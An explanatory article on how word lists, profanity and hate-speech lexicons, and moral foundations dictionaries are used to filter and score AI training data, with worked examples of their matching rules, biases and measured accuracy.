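# Word lists and moral lexicons as tools for filtering and scoring AI training data

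## How a word list turns text into a decision

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text that people have already written, and its developers have to choose that text. Most of it comes from the open web, where pornography, abuse and spam are mixed in with encyclopedias and news. A single corpus can hold hundreds of millions of pages, too many for people to read. A word list, or blocklist, is one of the oldest ways to sort them and takes little computing power. When a text contains words or phrases on the list, a program removes it or sends it for further checks. A lexicon is a word list in which each entry also has a category or a numerical weight. Moral lexicons link words to moral categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

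Developers apply these tools at different stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning comes later and uses smaller, chosen data or rewards to shape how the model behaves. When developers use rewards, the model writes replies, a program scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained to score replies, usually from human judgments. It can also be as crude as a count of forbidden words.

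### Removing, labelling and scoring

The most familiar use of a word list is to remove text. When Google's researchers built the web corpus C4, they dropped every page that contained any word on the Shutterstock list, a public collection of obscenities (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019).

Labelling keeps the text and attaches information to it. Some developers have put a special token in front of each pretraining document to mark its quality, and later used the same token to steer what the trained model writes. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) notes a drawback, which is that the model still learns the harmful material and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) may bring it out. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey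 of 55 technical reports on language models, gives Meta's Llama 3 as another example of labelling. Its developers detected toxic text, left it in, and used the information at a later step.

A list can also score what a program writes. Darius Kazemi's *wordfilter* (2013), a small module for Twitter bots and other text generators, returns "true" when a sentence contains a listed string, so the bot's author can discard the sentence. In fine-tuning, a developer can use the same check to lower the reward.

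A wrong match does different damage depending on how the list is used. A filter removes a harmless page from the corpus, usually without anyone noticing. A wrong label stays attached to the text, where someone can find and correct it. If the list is used to compute a reward, the error recurs every time the model uses the word, and training gradually teaches the model to avoid a harmless word.

### Matching

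A typical filter first converts the text to lower case, so that capitals make no difference, and then searches it for the entries on the list. The programmer has to decide what counts as a match. Substring matching finds an entry wherever its letters occur in sequence, even inside a longer word, while whole-word matching finds it only where it isn't part of a longer word.

Programmers call the main weakness of substring matching the Scunthorpe problem, after a case reported in RISKS Digest (1996), an online forum about computer failures. Doug Blackie tried to register with the internet provider AOL and entered his home town, Scunthorpe, in England. The registration program refused the name because its second to fifth letters spell a vulgar word. After several discussions with AOL staff, Blackie found that the program would accept "Sconthorpe".

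Whole-word matching prevents a filter from flagging a listed word when it appears inside a longer one. Many filters use regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in which the code `\b` stands for the edge of a word. Regular-Expressions.info's *Word Boundaries* gives the pattern `\bword\b` for finding whole words only. However, programs differ in what they count as an edge. Some recognise only unaccented English letters as parts of words, so they treat an accented letter as a gap and can match a fragment of a French word as if it were whole. Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so a rule that requires a gap may never find a match.

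Whole-word matching misses plurals, compounds and new slang unless someone lists each form. Kazemi matched substrings instead because people keep coining new slang compounds, and he was willing to lose "homogenous" and "Pakistan" to avoid misses. That was sensible for a bot, which can always write another sentence. A corpus builder who did the same would delete pages about Pakistan, and other pages would not replace them.

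Wildcards are a compromise between matching whole words and matching any string of letters. In *bad-words-next*, a profanity-filtering package, an asterisk stands for any characters at the start or end of a word, and a plus sign for a repeated letter. The entry `ba+d*` matches "bad", "baaad" and "badly", but also "badge" and "badminton". A separate table of look-alike characters turns "@" into "a" and "1" into "i", which catches simple disguises. Stems in a moral lexicon can also match unrelated words. An entry `care*`, meant for "cared" and "careful", will also count "career".

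Even a perfect match shows only which word is present. IFTAS, an organisation that supports social media moderators, warns that someone who describes being called a slur by a stranger uses the same word the stranger did. It adds that groups sometimes reclaim words once used against them. No matching rule can separate these cases, because the word is spelled the same way in each.

### How many matches it takes

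Once the program has found matches, it needs a rule for deciding what to do with the document. C4 used the strictest rule, removing any page with a single match. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a project to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, sent a document on to a closer check only if it contained two or more blocked terms. A third kind of rule divides the number of matches by the length of the text. The filter for ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, removed documents in which this ratio was too high. It targeted pornographic pages stuffed with search-engine buzzwords, which have a high ratio of flagged words. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that the filter removed about 1 percent of the documents in each language.

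The choice matters most for long texts. Suppose that any given word has a chance p of being on the list. It escapes the list with chance 1 − p, and if the words are independent, all n words of a text escape with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance that the text contains at least one listed word is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in 10,000, an invented but not extravagant figure, the formula and its two-match counterpart give these results:

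| Length of text | At least one match | At least two matches |
|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 3.9% | 0.08% |
| 1,400 words | 13% | 0.9% |
| 5,000 words | 39% | 9% |
| 80,000 words (a novel) | 99.97% | 99.7% |

All four texts use listed words at the same rate, yet a one-match rule keeps nearly every short page and removes nearly every novel. Requiring two matches only raises the length at which this happens. The formula overstates how many texts contain a match because it treats words as independent. A writer who swears once is likely to swear again, so matches cluster in fewer texts. Longer texts are still more likely to be removed.

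In C4, the pages removed by the blocklist were longer on average than those that stayed, as the formula predicts. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published the corpus both with and without the blocklist step. The step reduced it from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the pages that stayed. The blocklist removed under 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text. Length may not fully explain this, because the kinds of page that contain listed words, such as fiction or long forum threads, may be longer anyway.

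A share-of-words rule removes the bias against long texts but introduces one against short texts. One listed word is 5 percent of a 20-word comment but a negligible share of a novel, and even a novel with one vicious page would pass.

### How much to remove

The program also needs a rule for how much text to remove when it finds a match, and a larger unit takes more harmless text with it. C4's filter removed the whole page if it contained a listed obscenity, but removed only the line if it contained the word "Javascript", which usually came from a warning to enable Javascript. Audits can use a different unit from the filters they examine. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the Shutterstock list by flagging single sentences, so their removal rates are a lower bound on what C4's page rule would remove from the same pages.

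The unit can also be as large as a website. The filters behind *FLUX* (2026), a web corpus, include a domain blocklist, which removed 12,057 documents, and three that look for strings in the web address, which removed 343, 2,545 and 396. These rules take very little computation because the program never has to open the text. But they remove everything on a listed site, including harmless pages, and miss any abusive page on an unlisted one.

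At the other extreme, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They tried to train models that knew little medicine but still knew biology, and used learned classifiers to decide which tokens were medical. In one version, the model could read those tokens but did not learn to predict them; in another, a blank marker replaced them. They trained models of 521 million parameters on corpora with 3 to 50 percent of the tokens filtered. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed biology ability less than removing whole documents did. A plain list of medical words would probably have done worse, because Rathi and Radford wanted to catch entire phrases such as "insert the catheter", and a list containing "catheter" would catch only that word.

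### Precision, recall and rare targets

Precision and recall measure how well each of these rules works. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of texts deserving a flag that get one. A longer list or a looser matching rule tends to raise recall and lower precision. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

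Precision depends heavily on how common the target is, and harmful pages are rare on the web. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to label 3 million pages from three web corpora. Pages that promoted harm, which they call toxic, made up 2.1 to 4.1 percent of each corpus.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 pages, 3,000 are toxic. A word list flags 90 percent of the toxic pages (2,700) and 8 percent of the 97,000 harmless ones (7,760). Its recall is 90 percent, but only 2,700 of the 10,460 flagged pages are toxic. That is a precision of 26 percent, so about three in four flags are false alarms. If half the pages had been toxic, the same match rates would have given a precision of 92 percent.

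In the example, raising recall to 100 percent increases precision only to 28 percent, whereas halving the rate of false matches increases it to 41 percent. False matches are hard to reduce with a list because many harmless pages share the vocabulary of harmful ones. Mendu and colleagues use a separate category, "topical", for pages that discuss a harm without promoting it, such as news reports of violence or advice on preventing suicide. Topical pages made up 3.4 to 10.6 percent of the three corpora. In C4, they outnumbered toxic pages by about three to one, even after blocklist filtering.

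Published precision figures also need careful interpretation, because they depend on how common toxic pages are in the test set. Mendu and colleagues tested their method on 491 pages, of which perhaps a third are toxic, a far higher share than on the web. Precision measured on those pages is therefore a poor guide to precision on an ordinary crawl.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to the flagged text. A developer with more web text than they can use may not mind losing a tenth of it if the losses are spread evenly across subjects and speakers. The losses are seldom even, because the same subjects and speakers repeatedly match the same entries on the list.

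### From a plain list to a model that uses context

Lists and learned classifiers look like rival technologies, but the simpler ones compute nearly the same thing. Let x_i be the number of times word i occurs in a text, and w_i a weight for that word. The program adds up

score = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + …

and flags the text when the score passes a threshold. In a plain list every listed word has weight 1, every other word has weight 0, and the threshold is a single match. In a weighted lexicon, people set the weights, so a slur can count for more than a mild oath. A linear classifier over word counts uses the same sum, but a computer chooses the weights to fit examples that people have already labelled. It is a lexicon with learned weights.

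A weighted lexicon can score text by degree with almost no extra computation, though someone has to justify each weight. Learned weights bring in words that no one would think to list. They can also be negative, so "helpline" might lower the score of a page that mentions suicide. Learning the weights requires labelled examples, and any prejudice in the labels goes into the weights. If an identity term such as "gay" appears mostly in the abusive examples, the classifier will treat it as evidence of abuse, although an auditor can detect this by looking up the term's weight.

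None of these sums can give one word two meanings. Rathi and Radford's example is "virus", which belongs to medicine in one text and to computer security in another. A model that reads words in context computes a different internal representation for each occurrence from the words around it. This is the largest gain on the continuum, but it sacrifices inspectability. Their final classifier uses a language model with 224 million parameters, none of which can be looked up as the entry for "virus". On their test set, that classifier reached an F1 of 0.894, against 0.812 for a larger, general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, because they had trained the smaller model on text close to the task.

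Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built most of this range of methods in one project to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute was a list of dangerous names, which scored each document by how densely the names occurred. They also used FastText, a fast classifier over words and pairs of adjacent words, and a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, which needed orders of magnitude more compute than FastText. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.96, against 0.94 for the small model, but was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus. The difference in F1 may mean little, since the test documents were synthetic. When the team trained models on filtered data, adding Sonnet as a second check gave worse results than using the small model alone.

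Developers can also combine a word list with a classifier. EleutherAI's pipeline runs the word list first, using simple string lookups on ordinary processors, and about 90 percent of documents pass. Only documents with two or more blocked terms go to ModernBERT, a classifier that uses context. The list's false positives then take extra computing time but don't by themselves remove any text. The list's recall becomes more important, because the classifier never receives the documents that the list misses. If each stage catches 90 percent of the harmful text that reaches it, the two together catch 81 percent.

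## Profanity and hate-speech lists before large language models

Websites used word lists to moderate their users long before AI developers applied them to training data. Forum operators often copied one another's lists, as Sood, Antin and Churchill noted in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* (2012). One list came from phorum.com. Another came from noswearing.com, where visitors submitted and defined words, so it picked up newer slang. Companies that hosted online communities also supplied lists. ONEsite gave each community a starting list of about 130 words, and the community could add or remove entries and decide whether each one should also match part of a longer word.

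What counted as profane depended on who compiled the list. For *FLOSS as a Source for Profanity and Insults* (2015), Squire and Gazda counted swear words on the mailing lists of free-software projects. They started with the seven words at issue in FCC v. Pacifica Foundation, a 1978 US Supreme Court case about broadcasting, but dropped four because hardly anyone on the Linux developers' mailing list used them. They also noted that letting users add words to a filter helps it keep up with new slang but allows anyone to add harmless words.

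Some early collections were unrelated to moderation. *A Multi-Lingual Dictionary of Dirty Words* (Sjöbergh and Araki, 2008) described a database of about 3,200 words, mostly English, with several hundred in Japanese. Researchers used it to generate jokes and detect emotion. Sjöbergh and Araki sorted the words by general meaning, such as the body part a word refers to. An entry could also have a label for nuance, such as cute (for use with children), clinical, or very rude. A moderator could have used these nuance labels to let clinical terms through, but only if the labels had been copied along with the words.

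Developers kept copying earlier work for years. *LanguageFilter*, a code library adapted from an older one, includes ready-made lists for hate, profanity, sex and violence. A much larger list, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, extends the Shutterstock list by merging many others from around the web, some of them abandoned. It has over 50,000 entries in 75 languages, including 33 in Klingon, and its compiler still asks for native speakers to review them. When lists are merged on this scale, one forum's odd choice can end up in filters run by people who have never heard of the forum.

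### Why moderators used lists

The alternatives were poor. The social news site that Sood and colleagues studied received 1,655,131 comments between March and May 2010, or about 18,000 a day. Staff at a small site could read everything, but staff at a site this size could not. Sites could ask users to report bad comments, but groups of users could collude to abuse the system. A shared list cost nothing, ran instantly and gave the same answer every time. It also spared people some of the reading, which Timothy Quinn, the founder of the hate-speech database Hatebase, called "a horrible job for a human being" in Milenio Stadium's *Who determines what's hate?*

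People could also see why a word list had flagged their text. When someone tried to sign up to a ONEsite community with a listed word, an error message showed where the word was, so the person could change it. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) argues that because hate speech can lead to punishment in the European Union, a person whom a system wrongly flags needs to know the reason in order to contest it. With a list, the reason is the matched word. But a user who knows which word was flagged can respell it to get past the filter.

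### How well lists found profanity

Sood and colleagues tested how much profanity the shared lists found. They drew 6,500 comments at random from the news site and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each contained profanity, including disguised forms such as "@ss". At least three workers judged each comment. The researchers kept the 6,354 comments on which at least 66 percent of the workers agreed, and 9.4 percent of those contained profanity.

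To catch disguised spellings, they added edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or change to turn one word into another. "Cr@p" is one change away from "crap". Their program flagged a word if its distance from a listed word equalled the number of punctuation marks in the word being checked, or fell below a threshold that varied with that word's length. In a pilot, this wrongly flagged "shirt" and the name "Mike", so the program skipped words in an English dictionary or a list of first names. They also tried stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that "swearing" matches "swear", and trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on the workers' labels.

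| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| phorum.com list | 64% | 20% |
| noswearing.com list | 56% | 37% |
| Both lists | 52% | 39% |
| noswearing.com list with stemming | 53% | 40% |
| noswearing.com list or edit distance | 55% | 42% |
| Classifier | 84% | 42% |
| Classifier, noswearing.com list or edit distance | 62% | 64% |
| Classifier, confirmed by the list or edit distance | 90% | 20% |

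The lists missed most of the profanity. Their accuracy, the share of all comments judged correctly, was about 91 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored almost the same. Edit distance raised recall by only five points, or about 30 of the roughly 600 profane comments. Either few of the missed comments contained disguised words or the method failed to recognise most of the disguises.

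Precision was surprisingly low for lists meant to find swear words, probably because the workers and the people who wrote the lists disagreed about which words were profane. Combining the classifier with the lists gave the best balance of precision and recall, because they found partly different comments. A moderator who wanted to remove comments automatically could instead require the classifier and a list-based check to agree, but this method found only a fifth of the profanity.

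### Hatebase and the problem of hate speech

Hate speech is harder to detect than profanity because it depends on what the speaker means. The best-known list of slurs, Hatebase, began as a tool for predicting genocide. The Sentinel Project, a group that monitors the risk of mass atrocities, launched it with Mobiocracy in March 2013. Volunteers edited the vocabulary and logged "sightings" of terms by place to show monitors where hate speech was spreading. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Hatebase* (2013), the group acknowledged the limits of vocabulary. In Rwanda, "cockroaches" had become a word for Tutsis, and a threat such as "their days are numbered" contains no suspicious word.

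Hatebase had an unusually explicit rule for inclusion. Its *What qualifies as hate speech?* listed four questions for contributors who were unsure about a term: whether it refers to a specific group, whether someone could use it with malicious intent, whether objective sources document it, and whether finding it in a random tweet could mean something. The second criterion is easy to satisfy, since people can use many ordinary words maliciously. This matters a good deal when someone uses the list to judge a single message, but little when they use it to monitor a region, because a steady background of innocent uses doesn't hide a sudden rise.

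For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for Hatebase terms, found 33,458 users who had written them, and downloaded those users' timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. Paid workers sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive language that was not hate speech, or neither. The workers had a written definition and were told to consider context, because even a very offensive word did not necessarily make a tweet hateful. At least three people judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label, which produced 24,802 labelled tweets.

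Only 5 percent of the tweets were hate speech by majority vote, and only 1.3 percent unanimously. Another 76 percent were offensive but not hate speech, and 16.6 percent were neither. Some of the harmless tweets were in the sample only because Hatebase listed "bird" and "charlie". The lexicon's precision in detecting hate speech was therefore about 5 percent on these tweets. The study could not measure the lexicon's recall because every tweet in the sample contained a listed term.

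Davidson and colleagues then trained a logistic regression classifier on the labels, using single words, two- and three-word phrases, parts of speech, readability and sentiment as features. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but most of the tweets were offensive, and it classified those well. For hate speech alone, precision was 44 percent and recall 61 percent, which is far better than treating every match as hate. The final model was apparently tested on tweets it had trained on, so these figures may be too high.

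The classifier often made mistakes because of the words a tweet did or didn't contain. It passed a tweet that contained no slur but said people who weren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants had no right to be alive. It wrongly flagged a tweet by a gay man who was pleased to see an openly queer actor in a leading role. The human labels had problems too. Workers tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, and some marked a tweet against the team name "Redskins" as hate speech, probably because they had skimmed it.

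The team advised anyone who must use a lexicon to prefer a short, precise one to a long one with higher recall. They published a reduced version of Hatebase, which later audits of training data used. The owner of the code repository with the reduced list no longer maintains it, according to a notice there, and the original ended in 2022, according to Hatebase's *What other hate speech data sources are available?*

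### Classifiers trained on keyword searches

Davidson and colleagues had a good reason to search by keyword, because hateful tweets are rare. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022, and on average only 0.7 percent were hateful. At that rate, a researcher who wants 1,000 hateful examples must pay people to read about 143,000 tweets, compared with 20,000 at the 5 percent rate that Davidson and colleagues found. But the keyword list then determines which kinds of hate appear in the classifier's training data.

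Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, measured the effect by checking three datasets against 1,532 Hatebase slurs and 298 swear words. In the Davidson dataset, only 22 of 1,430 hateful tweets contained no listed word, so a classifier has very few examples from which to learn to recognize hate without slurs. AbuseEval's creators had used milder search terms, such as "you are" and "gun control", and about three-quarters of that dataset's abusive posts contained no listed word. Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT, a language model that reads words in context, on each dataset separately, and each time it tended to classify posts without listed words as harmless.

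One benefit of searching for slurs was that it also collected harmless tweets containing listed words. The Davidson dataset has almost 4,000 of them, and a model trained on it wrongly flagged such tweets much less often than models trained on the other two datasets. These examples help a classifier, provided that annotators have interpreted them correctly.

Searching by topic creates a different problem. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined a widely used Twitter dataset whose creators had searched for terms likely to appear alongside abuse. It contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. When Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, the classifier labeled 70 percent of them abusive, though at most 5 percent were. The way the dataset was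 gathered had led the classifier to treat "football" much as if it were on a list of bad words.

Tests on held-out tweets from the same dataset don't reveal these problems, because those tweets came from the same search as the training tweets. The BERT model that Yin and Zubiaga trained on the Davidson dataset had an average F1 across the three labels of 0.75 on held-out tweets from that dataset, but 0.63 and 0.48 on the other two datasets. The drop was larger on random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues scored public hate-speech models by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, and found that it was 40 percent on academic datasets and 9.4 percent on their random sample. Some of that gap arises because hate speech is rare. The models also confused hateful tweets with merely offensive ones, and the academic datasets concentrated on different target groups from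 those Twitter users most often attacked.

### One word, several uses

"Queer" can be an insult, or a victim can repeat it when describing one, but a man may also call himself queer on a dating profile or in a joke with a friend. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of language models as moderators, defines reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or shared identity within the group the slur targets. Membership alone doesn't make a use friendly, because people can also insult members of their own group.

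Harmless uses of slurs are common. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) describes 40,000 Reddit comments that each contain a slur. Annotators sorted them into derogatory uses, reclaimed uses, other harmless uses, and words that only look like the slur. A list of those slurs would have flagged every comment, but only 51 percent were derogatory. The collection deliberately included both supportive and hostile communities, so this figure is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole.

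Whether a slur does harm depends on who uses it and why. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), annotators judged posts containing slurs for LGBTQ people, first as if a member of the group had written them and then as if an outsider had. They were most likely to judge an insider's post harmful if it applied the slur to someone else or used it sarcastically. They were more lenient with outsiders who quoted the slur, recalled an incident, discussed the word or objected to it.

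Giving a filter the speaker's identity is difficult. Davidson and colleagues noted that details about authors on social media are often missing or unreliable. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict from the text whether a writer belonged to the LGBTQ community, then used what it had learned to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. Their system was statistically no better than an ordinary BERT classifier. Guessing people's sexuality also has obvious dangers.

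Learned classifiers make the same mistake with slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, includes a word that is a misogynistic insult in mainstream English but high praise among some queer speakers. Two toxicity classifiers flagged 7.8 and 31.2 percent of its examples, all of them harmless. Classifiers have a similar problem with everyday African American English, because some speakers use a form of a racial slur as an ordinary word for a friend. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found that classifiers trained on the Davidson dataset and four others flagged tweets in that dialect more often.

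## Moral lexicons and how accurately they read text, 2009 to 2026

A moral lexicon contains mostly ordinary words, such as "protect", "duty" and "father", whereas profanity and slur lists consist mostly of words that people avoid in polite writing. Psychologists built the first moral lexicon to study how liberals and conservatives differ. AI researchers have since used these lexicons to measure the moral content of text, and sometimes to provide rewards in fine-tuning or to test reward models.

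### Moral foundations theory

Most moral lexicons take their categories from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong mainly by fast intuition, and these intuitions have five innate foundations, each of which evolved in response to a problem of social life. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the problems: protecting children (care), gaining from two-way partnerships (fairness), holding a group together (loyalty), getting on within a hierarchy (authority) and avoiding infectious disease (sanctity). Each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice, such as care with harm or loyalty with betrayal. Culture affects how much weight people give each foundation. In American studies, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives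 draw on all five more evenly. Haidt later proposed a sixth foundation, liberty, but the most widely used lexicons leave it out.

### From hand-picked words to crowd-sourced weights

Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek introduced the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) in 2009. They chose its words from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, and used it to compare Unitarian and Baptist sermons. The dictionary has a virtue and a vice category for each foundation, plus one for general moral words such as "good" and "wrong". *Morality-based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* (2021) counts 324 entries in the dictionary, of which 156 are whole words and 168 are stems. Words that match the stem `venerat*`, such as "veneration", are counted under authority.

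A text's score for each foundation is usually the share of its words that appear on that foundation's list. A word can count towards two foundations, as "exploit" does for care and sanctity.

Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released a larger version, MFD 2.0, in 2019. They began with typical words for each foundation, used a word embedding to find similar ones, and checked the candidates by hand. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. MFD 2.0 has just over 2,000 words. According to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, that is about 210 per category, compared with about 32 in the first dictionary. Every word still counts equally, so "discomfort" adds as much to the care score as "genocide".

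MoralStrength, which Oscar Araque, Lorenzo Gatti and Kyriaki Kalimeri published in 2020, adds graded ratings for about 1,000 lemmas (the dictionary forms of words). Each rating runs from 1, for a moral foundation's vice, to 9, for its virtue.

In all of these lexicons, a word's category or rating came from people thinking about the word by itself. For the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, or eMFD (2021), Frederic Hopp and colleagues took the weights from people reading news articles. They recruited 854 Americans online, assigned each of them one foundation per article, and asked them to highlight the passages that expressed it. The annotators covered 1,010 articles, mostly about politics. The team then calculated a weight for each word and foundation:

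weight = times highlighted ÷ times seen

A word's weight for a moral foundation is the share of times that annotators looking for that foundation highlighted the word when they saw it. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "suffer", which has a care weight of 0.32 because annotators looking for care highlighted it 32 percent of the time. The lexicon has 3,270 words, each with five weights.

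Because people highlighted whole passages, words that merely appeared near a moral statement also received weights. "Tortured" and "cruel" are among the top words for care, but so are "pocket" and "drivers". A lexicon built this way also reflects the news of the period, not only people's moral intuitions. Two of the top words for sanctity are "swamp" and "rigged". The articles date from November 2016 to January 2017, just after an election in which Donald Trump had promised to "drain the swamp" and called the system rigged, which probably explains both words.

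In one of the team's own tests, the weights did slightly better than plain counts. The eMFD scores explained 2.9 percent of the variation in how often people shared news articles on Facebook, compared with less than 1 percent for either of the older dictionaries.

### What the eMFD score ignores

To score a document, the program looks up every word, keeps those in the lexicon, and averages their weights. If m words match, and w_1 to w_m are their weights for care, then

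care score = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_m) ÷ m

The other four foundations work in the same way. The table applies the formula to two short sentences. The program first discards very common words such as "they", "do" and "not", so "suffer" is the only match in each sentence. For comparison, the last column gives the score from a simple count, using a dictionary that lists "suffer" under care.

| Sentence | Care score, eMFD | Care score, share of words |
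|---|---|---|
| They suffer. | 0.32 ÷ 1 = 0.32 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| They do not suffer. | 0.32 ÷ 1 = 0.32 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

The eMFD gives a statement and its denial the same score. The simple count falls only because the second sentence is longer, and "They do often suffer" would also score 0.25. The eMFD also stores a sentiment value for each word, but this is an average from the original news passages, so a "not" in a new text can't change it.

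How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Both sentences are about suffering, and a researcher who only wants to know whether a text concerns care would be right to count both. Human annotators did something similar for *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3,000 tweets with moral labels. They labelled "No one should suffer just because they're different" as harm, although the writer is objecting to harm. But a developer who wants to remove cruel text, or to reward a model for kind replies, needs to know what the writer is saying about suffering, and the score doesn't include that.

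Averaging over matched words also has odd effects. A 1,000-word article whose only match was "suffer" would score 0.32, the same as the two-word sentence. Adding a second listed word with a care weight of 0.10 would lower the score to 0.21, even though the article would then have more words related to care.

Nguyen and colleagues scored 6,800 Reddit posts about family conflicts and found that the number of eMFD matches had a correlation of 0.98 with post length, compared with 0.59 for the MFD and 0.72 for MFD 2.0. The eMFD score of a long post is therefore an average over many weakly moral words, which tends to pull long posts towards similar middling values. With the older dictionaries, a single match can decide the result. In one 140-word post, the only match for authority was the word "refuse".

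### Disagreements between lexicons

The dictionaries share fewer words than one would expect if they measured the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues found 281 words in both the MFD and MFD 2.0, which is just under half of the MFD, after expanding its stems into whole words, and 14 percent of MFD 2.0. Almost nine in ten eMFD words appear in neither.

Some of the gaps are accidental. MFD 2.0 contains "deify" but not "deified", so a program counts "deified" only if it first reduces words to their base form. The list also contains "bully", which can be a noun, a verb or an old-fashioned adjective meaning "excellent".

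Other entries reflect the compilers' assumptions. MFD 2.0 lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care. The Reddit posts that mentioned a mother scored higher for care, and those that mentioned a father scored higher for authority and lower for care. A developer who used these scores to select caring text would select more text about mothers.

These entries can change a study's conclusions. An earlier analysis of the same Reddit forum, where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute, used MFD 2.0 to find which foundations mattered in each topic. For posts about family and marriage, it picked out every foundation except fairness. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a trained model, only loyalty stood out. The dictionary's vocabulary may explain much of the difference. MFD 2.0 includes "wife" (under loyalty) and "marry" (under sanctity) as well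 as "father" and "mother", so an ordinary account of a family quarrel can match four foundations without containing any moral argument. The two methods also disagreed on most of the other topics.

### Lexicons against trained models

The trained model in that comparison was Mformer. Nguyen and colleagues built it by fine-tuning a separate copy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for each foundation. They used 87,135 human-labeled tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments, keeping back a tenth for testing.

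They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method scores a random text that expresses a foundation higher than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Mformer scored between 0.83 and 0.85, depending on the foundation. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that used sentence embeddings from another language model, scored 0.76 to 0.81. All three dictionaries scored lower than logistic regression, although each new version tended to improve on the last. The dictionaries still beat a method that scored 0.51 to 0.59 by comparing the average embedding of a text with that of a few seed words.

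Mformer's headline gain of 4 to 12 percent is over logistic regression, so its lead over the dictionaries was larger. The test may even have favored the eMFD, because the eMFD's weights came from the same highlighted news articles that supplied the correct answers for the news sentences. Mformer had not trained on the sentences in the test.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Mformer on four outside datasets, and it also did well on most of these. It scored 0.81 to 0.86 on arguments from debate websites, but only 0.65 to 0.75 on moral rules that people wrote in response to chatbot replies. The dictionaries often did little better than chance on another collection of everyday moral rules.

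Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, in *MoralBERT* (2024), compared a trained model with MoralStrength. They fine-tuned BERT on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, with one classifier for each of ten labels, the virtue and vice of each foundation. They also tested GPT-4, giving it a description of the labels but no examples. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the ten labels. The first column measures only how well a method finds posts with the label, and the second gives equal weight to recognising posts without it.

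| Method | F1, moral label only | F1, both classes |
|---|---|---|
| MoralStrength lexicon | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Word embeddings with a random forest classifier | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, without examples | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| MoralBERT | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| MoralBERT, adapted to differences between platforms | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The paper's summary reports an improvement of 11 to 32 percent, meaning percentage points, a range that covers all the competing methods. Against the lexicon, the gain was 22 points on the first measure and 12 on the second.

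The lexicon scored only five points below GPT-4 on the first measure and beat it on four of the ten labels, including fairness and authority. It scored slightly above the best version of MoralBERT on degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity, though the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison with GPT-4 is approximate because GPT-4 was tested on only a sample of the posts, since running it on all of them would have cost too much.

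MoralBERT needed suitable labelled text for training. When Preniqi and colleagues trained it on Twitter and Reddit and tested it on Facebook posts about vaccination, the better version's F1 for the moral label was only 0.24, about the same as GPT-4's 0.25. Agreement among the people who labelled the Facebook posts was also low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people disagree this much about which posts express which values, no lexicon or model can match all of them.

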